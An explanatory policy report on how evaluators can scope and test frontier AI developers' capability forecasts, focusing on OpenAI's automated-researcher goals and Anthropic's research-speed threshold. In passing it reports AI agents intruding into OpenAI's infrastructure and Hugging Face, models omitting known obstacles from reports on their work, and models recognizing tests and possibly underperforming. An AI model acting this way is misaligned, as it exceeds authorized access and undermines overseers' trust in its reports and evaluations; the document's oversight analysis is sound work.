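# How national-security evaluators should scope their review of frontier AI developers' stated capability trajectories

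## What a stated capability trajectory is and who reviews it

A stated capability trajectory is what an artificial intelligence (AI) developer has said, in a plan, forecast, measurement or filing, about what its systems will be able to do and by when. The statements that matter most to governments come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known.

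The United States and the United Kingdom run offices that test these models for dangers to national security. Testers might ask a model to break into a computer network, or probe whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon, and record how far it gets. Evaluators can review a stated trajectory before there is a model to test, so they have to choose a scope of review, meaning which developers, systems, capabilities, stages of development and evidence to examine. They will miss the ability that ends up doing damage if the scope is too narrow, and a small staff will have more corporate forecasts than it can handle if the scope is too wide. The American office has a small staff, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year.

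### Four forms of statement

The simplest form is a dated plan. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how the company uses AI in its own research, gives a target of an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The date is exact, but the capability is loosely defined. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). Fortune (2026) describes the same goal as a system that could set its own research questions, while The Information, covering the livestream where OpenAI gave the date, wrote only of more advanced AI research. In April 2028, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether OpenAI had met its target, though missing it would mostly just embarrass the company.

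In a safety framework, a developer commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of ability, usually without giving a date. OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework. On August 7, 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, a new model, might have "critical" cyber capabilities under that framework, and it confined work on Astra to research environments with higher security. Frameworks tend to be clearer about the safeguard than about when it applies, and developers can change their own frameworks. A developer that broke its framework used to risk only its reputation, but California now allows fines against large developers that don't follow theirs.

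Developers also publish measurements of their own progress. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labor. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with tools such as a code editor. This is in a sense the most exact of the four forms, but it measures how long the agents ran, not how much they advanced the research. OpenAI concedes that its logs miss some usage, that "researcher" covers anyone in the research organization, including managers, and that the easiest things to count, such as the amount of code, have an uncertain relation to research progress. Nobody outside the company can repeat the count without its logs, so an error would probably go unnoticed.

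A single measurement is little help in predicting future capabilities, but comparing it with an earlier one gives a trajectory. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison with Anthropic's figures: AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

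Securities filings are another source. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must register them, usually on a Form S-1, and describe the risks there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the risk that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The timing is vague. In the paraphrase in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, "near-future" models could substantially automate AI development, which is about as close to a date as the press accounts get.

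Filings are imprecise, but companies are legally liable for them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement, so a company's lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of and word each as a possibility. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The cover of the S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

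Reviewers would like exact claims that carry a real penalty for being wrong, but the exact claims and the penalties mostly appear in different documents. An evaluator who reads only the dated plans gets exact claims that companies risk little by making. Filings do carry a penalty, so companies have strong reasons to word them carefully, and an evaluator who relies on them alone gets statements that commit the companies to very little.

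### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a model must undergo review or get stronger safeguards. It replaces the vague claim that a model is getting dangerous with a condition that someone can check. There are four common ways to define a threshold.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under its AI Act, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Because compute measures only the calculation used in training, a developer with better methods can produce the same dangerous ability with less compute and stay under the threshold.

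A test score measures ability more directly. Evaluators pick a set of tasks and a pass mark, as the US government does with the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. But a score is only as informative as the test. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may find a way to earn points without doing the task.

Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it. The basic experiment compares volunteers who use the model with volunteers who use ordinary tools, such as a search engine. This is close to what a national-security evaluator needs to know, since the worry is often what a malicious user could do with help. But such trials are slow, and for the most dangerous tasks they must use harmless substitutes and volunteers who aren't attackers.

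A threshold can also be defined by an effect in the world. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, concerns how much AI speeds up progress in AI. Nobody can observe such an effect until it has at least begun, so before then the developer has to argue from weaker evidence that the model is still below the threshold.

As thresholds move from compute toward effects, they get closer to the harms people fear but become harder to measure. Compute is more useful for reviewing a plan because developers arrange their computing capacity well ahead. They can tell a government about next year's training run with some confidence, but they can only guess at next year's test scores.

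### Who does the reviewing

The main American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers, whom it cannot compel to cooperate, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the arrangement in May 2025, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The office doesn't yet have its own statute, but in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would give it one, according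 to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, leads work on the classified cyber benchmark. Its access to secret information gives it knowledge of real attacks that a civilian office may not have, but that access doesn't give it power over developers here. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the executive order makes participation voluntary for companies and doesn't impose licensing.

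Other parts of the US government have used legal compulsion. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the same company, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. A developer deciding whether to cooperate with a voluntary review therefore knows that other agencies have ways to compel it. It is hard to say whether that knowledge makes developers more forthcoming or leads them to disclose less.

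The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also depends on developers' consent, because no British statute obliges a company to hand over a model before release. According to ABC News' figures, UK AISI's annual budget is roughly eight times CAISI's, which lets it pay for more staff and tests.

Unlike the other bodies, the European Union's AI Office has the power under the AI Act to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model. The European Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is written mainly for models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how it applies to a model that never leaves the developer's premises.

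METR is an independent non-profit, not a government body, that measures what AI agents can do and reviews developers' own reports on risk. Its access depends on what a developer agrees to show it. It has leverage because it can publish its judgment and because a developer gains little from an outside review that readers don't believe.

### Five scoping choices

Whatever its powers, an evaluator who takes up a stated trajectory has to settle five things.

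- Whom to review. CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, by Financial Express' account. A voluntary scheme covers whoever agrees to join, which is a selection rule of a sort, though not one that anybody would choose on grounds of risk.
- Which capabilities. NIST directs CAISI toward "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The word "demonstrable" favors abilities that a tester can show today. A forecast about 2028 fits awkwardly under it.
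- At what stage. The possibilities run from the plan through training and internal use to the weeks before release and the period after it. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after public release, so the calendar turned on the release.
- On what evidence. An evaluator can rely on published statements, ask for internal records, test the model, or put its own people inside the company. GovAI recommends embedded auditors and also wants developers to report, among other things, how they allocate research spending and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions.
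- With what consequence. A review can end in a private note to the developer, a public report, extra safeguards, or a halt.

These choices affect one another, as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra illustrate. In the week after they took effect, the computing capacity that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning work (training by trial and reward) devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the machines. If so, restricting one model mostly moves work to other models, and an evaluator who reviews only the restricted model would record a steep slowdown when total activity had barely changed.

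### Why a plan is harder to review than a model

Evaluators can test a finished model, and a second team can repeat the test if the result is in doubt. A planned model can't be tested yet, so evaluators have only indirect evidence: whether the developer's earlier predictions came true, how much computing capacity it has bought, and whether measured trends point toward the stated date. This evidence helps them judge how likely the developer is to achieve the stated capabilities, but no amount of it can settle what the future system can do.

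The developer also has a commercial interest in what it says about its trajectory. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) repeats the charge, reporting that, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested a slowdown in AI development might benefit the world. The newsletter writer thezvi makes the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing to look like a normal company, even though its core business plan is to have AI build better AI and it claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

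Both complaints are plausible. A company has reasons to sound powerful to investors and recruits, and reasons to sound safe to regulators and customers. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the audience, so an evaluator can't correct for it by discounting every claim by the same amount.

The last difficulty is that a new capability may first appear in internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released. Internal deployment matters most for AI research automation, the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems, because a developer can use that ability without selling it. Internal use can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training ran on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An evaluator whose review starts with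 a planned release may begin after the capability has been in use for months.

In the worst case, evaluators who wait for the finished model will be too late. GovAI's paper, whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes how this could happen. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but AI systems that could do their jobs could be copied to add the equivalent of millions more. Those systems would help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again, and years of progress might then fit into months. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing, according to CBS News, that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and a government office with less access would find it even harder to keep up.

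How much weight this deserves depends on whether the loop runs that fast, and GovAI calls the evidence preliminary. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures. It argues that as agents take over the easier work, the tasks they can't do become the bottleneck, and computing capacity may become a tighter limit. People at the company still set the research priorities, and high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

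## OpenAI's timetable for an automated AI researcher

OpenAI has set two goals for automating its own research: an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it has already built the intern, which it defines as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher's work is meant to allow "iterative improvements", which presumably means each system would help to build the next.

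Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced both dates in autumn 2025. The Information reported that he spoke then of systems that could do AI research at the level of a research intern. In March 2026, the MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks of a few days. The words "well-defined" and "under human direction" come from OpenAI's September 2026 post declaring success. OpenAI may have had the fuller definition in mind all along, but a tester would design a much harder test for an "autonomous" intern than for one working "under human direction".

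### The measurements behind the intern claim

Most of the evidence in OpenAI's post is about how much its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Before June, the agents' total running time was still shorter than the research staff's working time, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had grown a lot too.

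These figures show heavy use of agents. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, they measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Success rates bear more directly on the claim. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify past sessions as successes or failures and sorted them by how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. Agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the last six months of data, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

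More than half of the agents' successes on the 4 to 8 hour tasks involved help, so they completed fewer than half of those tasks alone, even if they succeeded every time. Researchers often summarize an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. If only unaided successes count, the agents' 50% horizon over those six months was probably shorter than a working day, while the tasks in OpenAI's definition take a few days.

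This estimate may be too harsh. The agents improved during the period, so an average understates what they could do by the end of it, and some researchers may have stepped in when they didn't need to. The estimate also doesn't refute the intern claim, because OpenAI promised an intern that works under direction, and human interns often need correcting too. But OpenAI's definition sets no limit on the amount of direction, so a system that needs correcting every twenty minutes would meet it just as well as one that needs correcting once a day.

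### Turning the plan into reviewable claims

An evaluator can rewrite each goal as a claim with six parts and check which parts the developer has supplied.

| Part of the claim | Research intern | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| System | A "system"; the definition names no model or tools | The same gap, though Heaven describes many agents working together |
| Task | Well-defined research tasks, including some that take a few days | Advancing deep learning and alignment |
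| Human direction | "Under human direction", with no limit on how much | "Under human supervision", with no limit on how much |
| Success rate | No pass mark | No pass mark |
| Date | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| Observation that would show it false | None | None |

To assess the intern, the evaluator could start by fixing the model version, its tools and its computing budget. The budget matters because a larger one lets the agent make more attempts.

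Choosing the tasks takes more care. Researchers currently decide what to delegate, and they naturally pick tasks that agents do well. OpenAI also leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removes more open-ended work than routine work. In a fairer test, researchers would list upcoming tasks and estimate their length before any agent tries them, and the evaluator would draw a random sample from the list. The test also needs a definition of intervention. Supplying an idea the agent was missing should count against the system, but approving a file transfer should not.

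The finished claim might be that, by the end of September 2026, a particular model with its usual internal tools will complete at least half of 100 randomly chosen research tasks, each estimated to take two to four days. A task would count as complete only if it needed no more than one substantive correction per estimated day and researchers who didn't set the tasks accepted the result. With 100 tasks, chance alone could move the score by about ten percentage points either way. A score of 45 would be compatible with a true rate of 50%, while a score below 40 would be good evidence that the claim is false. OpenAI could reasonably argue for other numbers, but it should do so before anyone runs the test.

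The 2028 goal is harder to treat this way, because a researcher is supposed to help decide which tasks are worth doing. An evaluator would have to break it into smaller claims. For example, senior staff could compare the system's research proposals with their colleagues' without knowing which were which, and the claim would fail if they almost always preferred the human ones.

OpenAI already sorts its agents' output using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The taxonomy divides research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning accounts for a small share of the output, measured in tokens, the units of text a model processes. A decision to abandon a large training run takes one sentence, so a system could take over much of the planning before that share changed noticeably. Counting how many important decisions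 began with an agent's proposal would be more informative.

### The thresholds for self-improvement and cyber

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers the same ability without giving dates. It sets two capability levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

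For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research and development. OpenAI gives two signs of this. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and the other is a generation of model improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

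In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers today, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

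For self-improvement, the framework requires only stronger security controls at High. At Critical, in either category, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, its executives approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. An evaluator who saw only the rating would not know what OpenAI required before resuming development.

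Astra was the first model to test this. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High for cyber capabilities, but in early August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Before the designation, OpenAI had paused a significant number of Astra-related and cyber-related workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It later released the model. Whether the pause counts as the halt described in the framework depends on when OpenAI settled its Critical standard and what work went on before then, which internal records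 could show.

OpenAI may change the wording of the thresholds. It said in August that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The breach was an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI's September post on Astra still linked to its page on the April 2025 update, and in November the company was still rating new models High and Critical in the same categories. On November 18 it published safeguards for research, internal use and external release, including a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These safeguards cover how models are handled and don't redefine what a model must be able to do to meet a threshold, so the April 2025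 thresholds appear to be still in force. A reviewer should still note the framework version beside every rating, because a looser definition would make later models look safer.

### Why outsiders can't check a research-speed threshold

An outside team can test the cyber threshold if OpenAI gives it the model. The team sets up targets, lets the model attack them and counts the successful attacks. Irregular, a security firm, did this with GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems but solved none of the 15 hardest challenges.

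OpenAI's own testing suggests faster growth in this ability than Irregular's does. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's results show no improvement between the two models, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both results could be right because the tests differ, and a model can get better at exploiting known flaws in one browser without getting better at finding unknown ones elsewhere. UK AISI also tested the model, and an evaluator with several independent results can at least investigate why they differ.

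A threshold based on research speed doesn't allow this. It is a ratio:

speed-up = time an improvement took in 2024 ÷ time an equal improvement takes now

A model is Critical if it raises this ratio to five and keeps it there for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of an accelerated generation, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

Public release dates supply neither number, because they record when a company chose to ship a model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorized, and released GPT-6.2 nearly two months later. An evaluator working from release dates alone would miss a model and mistake a safety delay for slow research. To measure the real interval,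 the evaluator needs to know when OpenAI began each round of work and how the unfinished models scored.

The evaluator also has to work out what caused the speed-up, because more computing capacity or more staff could produce one without any self-improvement. METR tried to separate the models' contribution from other causes in a study of Anthropic. Researchers estimate that greater use of AI could account for about 80% of a recent acceleration there, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

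Even OpenAI may struggle to establish the 2024 baseline. Its published count of experiments per experimenter begins in January 2025. It probably has other, older records, such as code and training logs, but nobody can now observe how its researchers worked in 2024. The same problem affects the High threshold. OpenAI could randomly assign some tasks to researchers working without agents and measure the difference. That would be a good uplift study, but its baseline would be unaided work today, not work in 2024.

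Outsiders can't independently make the finding that would oblige OpenAI to halt development. An evaluator who wants to review that finding has to ask for training dates, computing use and interim test scores early, while those records are still being kept.

### The November rating

In July 2026, OpenAI found that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement, but it has since reported that a released model crossed it. According to passages that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models on November 17, rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol below High, and both models Critical in cyber. Infobae and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) give the same ratings.

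The card includes five tests of self-improvement. In one, the model must find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs. In another, it must write a small program that runs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version. The other three involve training models: making a small language model reach a set accuracy in less time, improving an existing model on a fixed budget, and competing against reference solutions on machine-learning problems.

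These tests are sensible, but each begins with a problem that someone has already chosen. None of them measures how much an assistant adds to the work of every researcher in the company, which is how OpenAI defines the threshold. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally. That is fair, but the rating then rests partly on a judgment that outsiders can't repeat. The job titles in OpenAI's statements don't help much either, since taken literally they would mean that its research assistant went from intern to mid-career engineer in the ten weeks between the September post and the November card.

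OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is deploying externally at this level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier. According to Infobae, OpenAI was already using the new Astra internally, and before expanding that use it checked the model's behavior and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Outsiders therefore received the card after the model was already in use.

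According to the card, both new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Later counts of successful research tasks could therefore be too high if they rely on agents' reports, so graders should inspect the results themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognizes a test might underperform on it. In that case, OpenAI's framework calls for better testing methods or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Evaluators should therefore be more skeptical of a finding that a model falls below a threshold than of a finding that it has crossed one.

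OpenAI also edited the card's wording about self-improvement on launch day, according to thezvi, from something like "this is coming" to something like "this might someday happen". Evaluators who intend to hold a developer to its statements should keep dated copies of them.

### Is the timetable promotion?

A skeptic could say that none of this deserves a government's time because the timetable is advertising. Gear Live (2026) advises readers to treat the intern claim as they would any company "grading its own homework". OpenAI does have a reason to advertise. Bloomberg reports that it is raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and a date for an automated researcher appeals to investors.

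One reply is that the timetable directs spending. Heaven reports that OpenAI has made the automated researcher its "North Star" and has brought together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to pursue it. The sums that researchers spend on agents every day also support this reply. This is decent evidence that OpenAI intends to build an automated researcher, and an evaluator could confirm that intention from records of computing use. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI will succeed by March 2028, since companies can spend heavily on a goal and still miss it.

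The defence that anyone can score a dated goal afterwards holds only if the developer and the evaluator agree on the terms beforehand. Although the intern goal was public for almost a year before it fell due, OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and announced the result, so it scored the goal itself.

The advertising theory also doesn't explain why OpenAI published how often people had to step in, which a company interested only in impressing investors would have left out. OpenAI also wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such admissions can help a company's reputation, but they also give reviewers specific claims to check.

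An evaluator can act without settling OpenAI's motives. When the November card came out, the 2028 deadline was about sixteen months away, which is enough time to agree on a task list, a limit on human help and a pass mark, and to try the method on the intern first. OpenAI says governments should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, so refusing such a test would be awkward.

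## Anthropic's research-speed threshold and METR's inside review

Anthropic has its own threshold for research speed, and in 2026 it let outsiders study the internal records that show how close the company is to reaching it. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls this threshold "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, this means AI has sped up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have security strong enough to stop the best-resourced hackers, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

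OpenAI promises to halt development at a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic sets a much lower threshold, at which it promises security and monitoring. On thezvi's reading of the original S-1, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, so crossing the threshold probably wouldn't lead it to pause alone.

The definition requires that progress double and that AI be the reason. An evaluator can check the first condition by measuring models over time, although the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. The second requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, which nobody can observe.

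### Anthropic's statements, February to November 2026

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed this argument in May and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, Anthropic had overlooked partial automation. METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could take over the work, and that this speedup could also be dangerous.

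METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Given only the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* dropped the objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence but repeated the point about partial automation. A government reviewer should likewise judge a developer's conclusion separately from the argument for it, because the developer could reuse a weak argument for a stronger model, and the conclusion might then be wrong.

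Over the summer, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the figure might imply about a researcher's total output. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double that output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is generous, since agents may write longer code. Even if he is right, doubling a researcher's output doesn't necessarily make the models improve twice as fast, because experiments also need computing capacity.

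In the August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

METR later read a private version of that report, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, which no measure of research speed is precise enough to distinguish from 2.

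In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording may have been literally true, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold. A reviewer should therefore ask a developer for its estimate and the range around it, as well as whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold.

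In September, Anthropic published the index behind the 26% figure, its estimate of the share of AI research work that Claude "leads". Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledged in its post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index is also only loosely related to speed. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any human time and gave no help with the rest, people would have 74% of the work left, and the company would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). In practice Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the true speed-up could be well above 1.35, but evaluators can't tell from the index how far above.

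Anthropic's system cards estimate the research speed-up directly. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic did not claim a doubling in either case.

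A few days before METR published its findings in November, Anthropic amended its S-1 to warn investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, quotes the wording. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that the warning concerned future models and that Anthropic had not found any current model to be past the threshold. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had not always recognized a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again.

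80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said, in its latest securities filing, that it has crossed its research-speed threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is evaluating the implications. If that is right, Anthropic's answer changed from "not yet" to "yes" in about three months, and the filing contains its plainest statement on the question.

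### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Their work equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

METR saw far more than outsiders normally do. Its list, which thezvi quotes, includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in the efficiency of training methods, headcount, staff surveys, and spending on agents over time. METR also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the company's best informed on the subject, met with the team often and spent substantial time collecting and analyzing data for it. Their help probably made it possible to finish the review in eleven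 weeks, but it also meant that METR relied on the company it was reviewing for part of the work.

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews kept to an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore mostly interpreted Anthropic's test results rather than producing its own.

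At the end of its review, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

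### What METR found

Most of the evidence that remained public comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on everything it saw, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. According to 80,000 Hours, almost all of them were near two, so the lowest figures are presumably outliers.

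The estimate depends heavily on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it includes new, unreleased models. thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. A review limited to released models could easily have reached that conclusion.

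METR is confident that this acceleration didn't come from Anthropic scaling up training compute faster than before. 80,000 Hours adds that a hiring spree, a lot of new data or a big research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted.

The public case that AI is responsible depends partly on timing. Scores began to rise faster around October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence. Staff also told METR that AI had sped up their research. One said that colleagues were finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked. Staff said most of the gain came from AI assisting people and little from AI working alone. Anthropic's February argument had overlooked this kind of partial automation.

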